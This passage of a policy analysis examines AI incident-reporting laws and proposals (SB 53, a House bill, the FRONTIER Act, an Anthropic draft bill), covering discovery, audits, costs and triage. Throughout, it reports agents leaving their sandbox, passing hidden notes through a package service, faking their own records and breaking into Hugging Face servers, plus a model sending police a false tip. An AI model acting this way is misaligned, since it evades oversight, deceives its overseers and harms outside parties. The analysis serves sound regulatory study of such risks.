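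California protects employees who tell the authorities that their company has failed to file a required report, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they don't have to be certain. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and the law makes it easier for them to win by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. LawAI also sees an incentive for companies to tell staff when they have filed a report, since employees who don't know it was filed may contact the attorney general.

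This protection is only as broad as the reporting trigger. An engineer at OpenAI who saw the scanning on 27 June could not have complained that the company failed to file a report, because California's law probably did not require one. California separately protects some employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, but they must work on critical safety incidents and reasonably believe there is a "specific and substantial danger". If the law had a pre-harm trigger that listed the event, the engineer could disclose the company's failure to file without having to predict a disaster.

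Contractors and outside evaluators would remain unprotected. LawAI points out that AI companies often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models, so contractors are well placed to see an escape. The labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although a lawsuit could cost it far more.

Audits do not depend on an employee having the courage to report a problem. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June, licensed auditors would look for critical safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If they found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or pay $1 million per violation. Some in the industry objected that the auditing was too aggressive. The FRONTIER Act would require an independent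 audit every year, with the results sent to federal officials, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). An annual audit could have revealed the unreported events of May and June, but probably not before July.

An outside organisation may notice the damage without knowing that AI caused it or whose AI it was. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Hugging Face could see that agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. The federal agencies recommend that developers set up a channel for affected organisations to contact them, but in a similar case this would help Hugging Face only if it had some idea which developer to contact.

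Investigators can use logs to settle what happened and who knew about it. The federal practices call for developers to preserve evidence and keep records that are hard to alter. This matters more for AI than for most industries, because the system under investigation may be able to edit the evidence. OpenAI's agents faked some of their own records in July. A developer would need to keep at least one copy of its logs where its agents could not alter it. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of how the organisation made decisions, such as who approved a change and what risks people had assumed. Those records could show whether a warning reached someone with the authority to file a report.

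Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection, but only up to a point. Suppose a company thinks that reporting an escape would cost it $50 million in lost contracts, and that there is a 5% chance the regulator will discover the missing report a year later. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty for concealment is $50,000. Under the House bill, the maximum after a year would be $730 million, so the expected penalty would be $36.5 million, which is still less than the cost of reporting. If better whistleblower protection or auditing raised the chance of detection to 10%, the expected penalty would be $73 million, and reporting would be cheaper than concealment.

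Real companies also worry about their reputations, and executives may refuse to break the law however much compliance costs. The arithmetic matters most for a company already looking for an excuse not to comply.

### What counts as discovery

A reporting deadline normally runs from when a company discovers an event, which may be long after the event happened. In the Philadelphia case, about two months passed before Anthropic noticed the false tip. A company with a seven-day deadline could take that long to notice an event and still comply by reporting it within seven days of noticing. The police criticised the delay in both detection and reporting. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents "immediately", but they can only do so once someone has noticed the incident.

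It is also unclear who has to know about an event before it counts as discovered. A monitor may record the event on Monday and raise an alert on Tuesday. An engineer may read the alert on Friday and mention it to a manager the following week, and the company's lawyers may decide a month later that the event meets the definition. Any of these could be called the moment of discovery. At OpenAI, one team saw agents using the package service as a message board in May, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know this, by the company's account. If the team's knowledge counts as the company's, the clock started about six weeks earlier than if only the leaders' does.

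New York's law and the House bill both improve on a rule that requires certainty, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period. Neither explicitly covers a company that should have known about an event but did not. A legislature could add that a company discovers an event when any employee whose job includes safety or security learns of it, or when a competent company would have noticed it. Whether an employee knew is fairly easy to check against messages and logs, but the second standard would require a court to decide how good a company's monitoring ought to be, which is difficult when methods change every few months.

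Not every automated alert should count as discovery. Sidhu and colleagues note that monitoring systems produce many alerts that people have to check by hand, and that balancing sensitivity against workload may get harder as AI systems grow. If each unread alert started a seven-day clock, the company's lawyers would have a strong reason to ask for fewer alerts.

### The incentive not to look

A company that never notices an escape breaks no rule by failing to report it. Raising the penalty for concealment does not change this, and it may make ignorance more attractive, because the company has more to lose if it finds an escape and handles it badly.

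Arnold and Llerena write that a company has a reason to do a weak risk assessment, or none at all, if it has to report only what it learns from the assessment and no law sets minimum standards for it. The House bill's categories for dangerous capabilities have this weakness. A developer must report that its model could help people make a biological weapon once it knows or reasonably believes so, but the reporting duty does not itself require the developer to test for that ability.

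Companies have their own reasons to look for failures. A developer wants to know if someone is stealing its weights or if its agents are about to attack another company, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July without a legal order. These motives are strongest for events that would hurt the company and weaker for an escape that does no damage, which is the kind of event a pre-harm trigger is supposed to reveal.

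The most direct remedy is to require a minimum amount of testing and monitoring. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring. The federal practices already recommend that developers monitor for unexpected activity and check that their monitors work, so a legislature could build on them. But a company could satisfy a simple rule by buying a monitor and ignoring the results.

A better rule would test the whole process. An auditor could stage 50 violations without telling the staff on duty, and count how many reach the person responsible for reporting. A staged violation might be a script that tries to leave the sandbox or copy a dummy file of weights. If 40 are reported to that person, the company catches roughly 80% of such events, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The regulator could then estimate what share of violations the company misses, which it cannot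 do from ordinary incident reports. But the estimate would apply only to the kinds of violation the auditor thought to stage, and a model that could predict what the monitor flags might be much harder to catch than a script.

Another remedy is to make reporting less dangerous for the company. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That would help others prevent the next incident, but it would also help anyone who wanted to sue or prosecute the company. Research by the think tank GovAI, which Hoefer cites, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, frank reports.

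The House bill strongly protects companies that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. Governments could still use the information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. The company would remain liable for the underlying event if someone could prove the case from other sources.

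This would remove much of the fear of reporting, but it might go too far. If a report showed that a developer had ignored repeated warnings, a state attorney general would have to build a case without using the report, and the company could argue in court that some of the evidence came from it. The line between preventing a danger and regulating the company is also unclear, since an official who read about a weak sandbox and ordered the developer to fix it would arguably be doing both.

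Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company does not suffer for finding its own problems. This would suit routine events better than serious ones, because an official cannot send follow-up questions to an unknown company. Anonymity would also offer limited protection, because there are so few frontier developers that the details of an incident might identify the company.

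The House bill protects reports without clearly requiring that they arrive on time. A legislature could protect only reports filed by the deadline, which would give companies a reason to file quickly. But a company that found a six-month-old escape in its logs would need protection too, or it might not report it. That company can still qualify if the deadline runs from discovery, but a company that put off reading its logs can too, unless the law also requires it to read them.

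## What early reports cost and what governments can do with them

A reporting rule broad enough to cover an AI escape that hurts nobody will also cover many events that would never have led to harm. Companies have to write all those reports, and officials have to read them and keep them secure. Someone could accept that early warnings exist, and that a law could make companies report them, and still think the reports are too much work for what a government would do with them.

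### The industry's letter against SB 53

In September 2025 three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) told California's legislature that they would oppose SB 53 unless it changed. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length, they argued that a developer may not know all the facts 15 days after discovering an incident, so the deadline should leave room for an investigation. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before the state could punish it.

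SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The associations also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of these summaries, which could "unintentionally make us less safe".

By then the bill required most incidents to be reported only if they had caused harm, and the associations' complaints would be stronger against a rule that required reports before any harm. When an agent leaves its sandbox, staff know less that day than they would after an injury and an investigation. There would also be many more events to report, most of which would never have led to harm. Each report might describe a weakness that nobody had repaired yet, and the engineers who understood the problem would have to stop working on it to explain it to the state.

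The complaint about fines is weaker, because the $1 million is only a maximum. The September amendments also narrowed the ban on false or misleading statements to exempt those a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The 60-day grace period would have done more damage to early reporting. Suppose California had required OpenAI to report the scanning that its staff traced to agents on 27 June. A 15-day deadline would have run out on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The grace period would then have let OpenAI file as late as 10 September without paying anything. A legislature could give companies time to correct mistakes in a report they have filed, but no extra time to file it.

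### Who pays

The form itself costs a company little to fill out. California asks for only a few facts, and Arnold and Llerena call this a "basic, low-cost reporting requirement". If two engineers and a lawyer each spent two days on it at $200 an hour, their time would cost $9,600.

Investigating an incident can cost far more. The outside investigators of the July break-in used about $400,000 of computing. A responsible company would pay for much of that work after a serious failure anyway, so a duty to report before harm occurs adds the most cost for minor events, which staff would otherwise fix without further investigation. The associations also wanted SB 53 to say that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unrelated firms have substantially modified. Without that limit, a developer might have to track what others do with its models, which is nearly impossible once anyone can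 download the weights.

The state's costs look modest. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Assembly's appropriations committee thought the Office of Emergency Services might need "in the low millions of dollars annually", and possibly a significant one-off sum for computer systems. That covers all the office's work under the law, including handling the internal risk summaries and writing an annual report. The Department of Justice would need at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired staff to enforce the law. A trigger that produced hundreds of reports a year would presumably cost more.

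The harm from leaks is harder to estimate. The associations supported their warning by citing Bommasani and colleagues, who advised that companies can publish general information about risks but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, giving advance notice to those who can fix them. This is good advice, but it isn't an argument against confidential reports to a state office, and if anything it favours telling a few people early.

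A leaked incident report could still do more harm than a leaked quarterly summary, because it may describe a specific way to break into a system. A full report on 8 July about the flaw that gave OpenAI's agents control of the package service would have explained how to attack the service's software. Other organisations may also have been running that software, and its maker may not yet have fixed the flaw.

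Developers file their reports through a secure portal on Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where the agency promises confidentiality. The exemption from public records requests keeps journalists and competitors from obtaining the reports, but it doesn't stop hackers. As a simple precaution, a company could leave out the technical details. It could tell the state that agents had taken over an internal service through a previously unknown flaw, and tell only the software's maker what the flaw was.

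### A break-even price

The earlier model of a race between a lasting fix and a first harm can give a rough idea of what a report is worth. With the same invented values, one precursor in 50 causes harm, the company reports half of the harmless ones, one report in ten leads to a lasting fix, and one first harm in ten is a catastrophe. Suppose also that a catastrophe costs $1 billion, the threshold in California's law.

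1. Each precursor has a 0.069 chance of ending the series, through either a harm or a fix. The series therefore lasts 1 / 0.069, or about 14.5 precursors, on average.
2. The chance that a precursor does no harm and the company reports it is 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49. Over 14.5 precursors, that makes about 7.1 reports.
3. Early reports lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 2.9%. Those 7.1 percentage points are worth $71 million on average.
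4. Dividing $71 million by 7.1 reports gives $10 million.

Early reporting therefore pays for itself if each report costs less than about $10 million, counting what the company and the government both spend.

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. A report has a 1-in-10 chance of producing a fix, and the fix prevents a first harm that had a 1-in-10 chance of costing $1 billion, so the report is worth 0.1 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $10 million. The chance that a precursor causes harm doesn't affect this result, which is a weakness in the model. The model assumes that the first harm is certain to happen without a fix, and it ignores how long that takes. If there were one precursor a month and only one in 5,000 caused harm, the first harm would be about 400 years away on average, yet the model would still value each report at $10 million. That value only makes sense for events that are fairly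 frequent or fairly dangerous.

This calculation also leaves out false alarms. If companies file 100 irrelevant reports for each genuine one, the $10 million is spread over 101 reports, and the break-even price falls to about $99,000 per report. That ratio is plausible, since analysts in the nuclear precursor programme's first study read about 115 reports for each precursor they found. By 2024 they needed to read only about 17, which would put the price at around $600,000.

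A company could easily fill in a form for less than $99,000, but it could not pay for a $400,000 investigation. At those costs, a duty to report failures before harm occurs would be affordable only if most reports were brief and officials requested full investigations of very few.

The table changes one value at a time.

| Change to the starting values | Price per genuine report | Price with 100 irrelevant reports for each genuine one |
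|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $99,000 |
| One report in 100 leads to a lasting fix | $1 million | $9,900 |
| One first harm in 1,000 is a catastrophe | $100,000 | $990 |
| The developer has a 5% chance of fixing the problem itself after each harmless precursor | $2.8 million | $27,000 |
| A catastrophe costs $100 billion | $1 billion | $9.9 million |

Nobody knows any of these inputs for AI, including the number of false alarms. The prices in the last column differ by a factor of 10,000, so a legislature could not use them to decide whether to pass a law. They are more useful for locating a disagreement. Someone who thinks one first harm in 1,000 would be a catastrophe should object even to the $9,600 form if false alarms are common, while someone who expects a $100 billion disaster should be willing to pay for investigations. (The model also leaves out smaller harms that a fix would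 prevent, so all the prices are somewhat too low.)

The expected harm from leaks can be measured in the same terms. If each genuine report had a 1% chance of leaking and causing a $1 billion catastrophe, the expected cost would be $10 million per genuine report, which would cancel out the benefit. If leaks of irrelevant reports were just as dangerous, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per report would be enough to cancel it out.

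### False alarms and triage

So far the calculation assumes that an irrelevant report wastes only money, but such reports also take up officials' time. Suppose an office receives ten genuine reports and 1,000 irrelevant ones each year, and has enough staff to examine 50 properly. If it picks them at random, it will examine a genuine report about once every two years. The chance that a genuine report leads to a fix drops from 10% to about 0.5%, and the break-even price drops to about $4,900, so the form would cost more than it was worth.

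Triage, a quick first sort to decide which reports deserve a closer look, can recover much of this loss. Suppose the sort throws out 900 of the irrelevant reports and, by mistake, two of the genuine ones. The staff then choose their 50 from the remaining 108 reports and examine nearly four genuine ones a year. The break-even price rises to about $37,000, even though the sort discarded a fifth of the genuine reports.

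Ziosi says that how California triages information about AI incidents is one of the early design choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. The state has less information to judge by than nuclear regulators did, because no one can calculate how close an escaped agent came to causing a catastrophe. An official could still ask whether the agent reached a system outside the company, whether staff could stop it promptly, and whether other developers have reported the same weakness. An official using these questions would easily have picked out the July break-in, but probably not the notes that agents left one another in May.

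### What cheaper reporting gives up

Arnold and Llerena would let a company that is still containing an incident send a simple notice, then a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask for it. This largely answers the associations' complaint about the 15 days, because a company can report that something has happened before it knows why. But a brief notice gives officials little to act on, especially if the company believes, as OpenAI did on 8 July, that it has already solved the problem.

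A legislature could also limit the duty to the largest developers, which can best afford it. In California, only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send summaries of their internal risk assessments, but any developer whose model passes a threshold of computing power must report incidents.

The trade associations objected to the revenue test because small companies can build dangerous models too. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and quoted Bommasani and colleagues, who caution against thresholds based on developer size. The objection is fair, even though the associations wanted a lighter law. A duty limited to the richest companies would have covered OpenAI in July but would miss a start-up with equally capable agents and a smaller security team.

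Confidentiality makes a company more willing to admit what went wrong, but it also keeps the information from outsiders who might understand it better than the state does. Arnold and Llerena point out that many of the best questions about the July break-in came from academics, sceptics and employees of AI companies, who could ask them because OpenAI's disclosure was public. A government that keeps reports confidential could partly make up for this loss by passing on warnings without naming the company, such as telling platforms that agents were using leaked access tokens without revealing whose agents they were.

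Different deadlines for different events would mean companies didn't have to treat every escape as an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would require a rapid response to only the few most severe incidents. They think many others, including events like the Hugging Face break-in, could be handled on a more relaxed timetable, and they see advantages in periodic reports. Periodic reports would work well for learning about common weaknesses but would be much less useful for stopping a failure under way, because people often realise only afterwards that an event was urgent. On 27 June OpenAI's staff decided that the test did not need to stop, so they would probably have waited until the next periodic report to mention the scanning.

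### What the recipient can do

In the model, halving a report's chance of leading to a fix halves its value, and a report that nobody acts on is worth nothing. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point without quantifying it, arguing that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society pays for the reporting and gets little of the benefit.

California's office can do more than store reports, but its means are limited. Its reporting page names the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which suggests that people who work on computer security will see the reports. On the same page, Cal OES offers public bodies such as cities and counties free membership of a national information-sharing network that helps organisations strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The state could use this network to warn a local government about rogue agents, but not to warn a private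 company like Hugging Face. The office has also gained some expertise, since Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report with Ziosi, now works there.

The House bill would have required a report on the June scanning by 4 July. An office that only files and summarises reports would have saved it for an annual summary. A body with the power to investigate could have asked whether anyone at OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, which is one of the questions Arnold and Llerena think authorities should ask. A team inside the company had seen one in May, when it noticed the message board.

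That answer could have changed what the report seemed to mean. If it had also revealed that agents had used leaked Hugging Face tokens, a body that could warn others would have had a reason to call Hugging Face. A body that could halt tests might have stopped OpenAI from restarting them on 7 July, at least until the company had cut the sandbox off from the package service. Either action would have required someone to ask a good question first and get a full answer. A regulator that can halt a system but has no staff who understand agents would not know which test to stop.

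Expertise and power together do not guarantee a response either, as the NRC's inaction after Davis-Besse shows.

States could get help from outside auditors, who Arnold and Llerena suggest could do the detailed fact-finding after an incident. They expect the federal government to lead on threats to national security, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. Yet some state laws limit what officials can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. The EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn of an American company's failure from European authorities. Each additional recipient makes a useful response more likely but also gives hackers another place to steal the report from.

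### Anthropic's draft bill

A federal power to stop a dangerous model could make early reports much more valuable, but how much more depends on when the government may use it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

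Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before suspending a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. The draft would also have overridden state laws on incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not issuing an order. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators could certify themselves, but liked its provisions on company security and handling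 containment failures.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* (Tom's Hardware). After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino as explaining that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz replied that offering the draft showed what Anthropic would settle for.

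There is a reasonable case for making the government go to court before it can block a model. Officials could block one out of political hostility or misunderstanding, and a mistaken order could do great harm to a company and its customers. A company may also report more frankly if it knows that an official cannot use the report to shut down its product the next day.

The requirement of an imminent risk is harder to reconcile with early reporting. A precursor event is often several steps away from harm, so a report about one would rarely show that a catastrophe was about to happen. A court would probably not have found that the scanning of 27 June posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, and the break-in that followed caused nowhere near that much.

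Getting a court order also takes time. If officials need two days to read a report and see that it matters, five to obtain the company's records, five to analyse them and seven to get the order, they need 19 days in total. A report on 29 May would have given them enough time, because the agents entered Hugging Face's servers 43 days later. A report on 30 June would have left only 11 days, and one on 4 July only seven. Even without a court order, officials would have needed 12 days, one more than they had after 30 June.

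The report that left enough time was also the one with the weakest evidence, which would hardly have justified a court order.

A government could match its response to the strength of the evidence. It could phone the company about a first odd sign, demand records if the answer was unsatisfactory, and order a stop only for something worse. In the example, an official who read OpenAI's report on 8 July and spent two days on it could still have called on 10 July to ask the company to keep its agents offline for a week, though OpenAI would have been free to refuse.
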